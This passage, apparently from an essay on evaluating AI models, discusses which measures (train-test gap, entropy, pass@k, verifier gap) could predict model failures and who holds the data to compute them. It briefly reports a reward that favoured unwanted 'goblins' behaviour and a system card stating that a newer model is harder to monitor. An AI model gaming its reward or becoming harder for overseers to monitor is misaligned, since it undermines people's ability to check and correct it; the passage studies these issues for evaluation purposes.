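The first three rows are empty partly because outsiders lack the data to fill them. Computing a train-test gap requires the training prompts, and measuring entropy requires the model's token probabilities. Developers of widely used models keep both private, along with their usage records. Researchers who study open models have the prompts and probabilities but usually have no users to observe.

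A single measure probably can't predict every kind of failure. The train-test gap couldn't have revealed the goblins, because the reward favoured them on new prompts too. Pass@k matters mainly where a tool can check many attempts. Each measure therefore needs testing against the failure it should predict, which for the verifier gap is accepted work that later turns out to be wrong.

Such tests are becoming more feasible. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes monitoring all external use of the model that involves tools, which would give it failure rates for the traffic that its published simulation study left out. The company could compare those rates with measurements from the same model's training, across checkpoints and releases. This would require the monitor to keep working, and OpenAI reports in the card that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.
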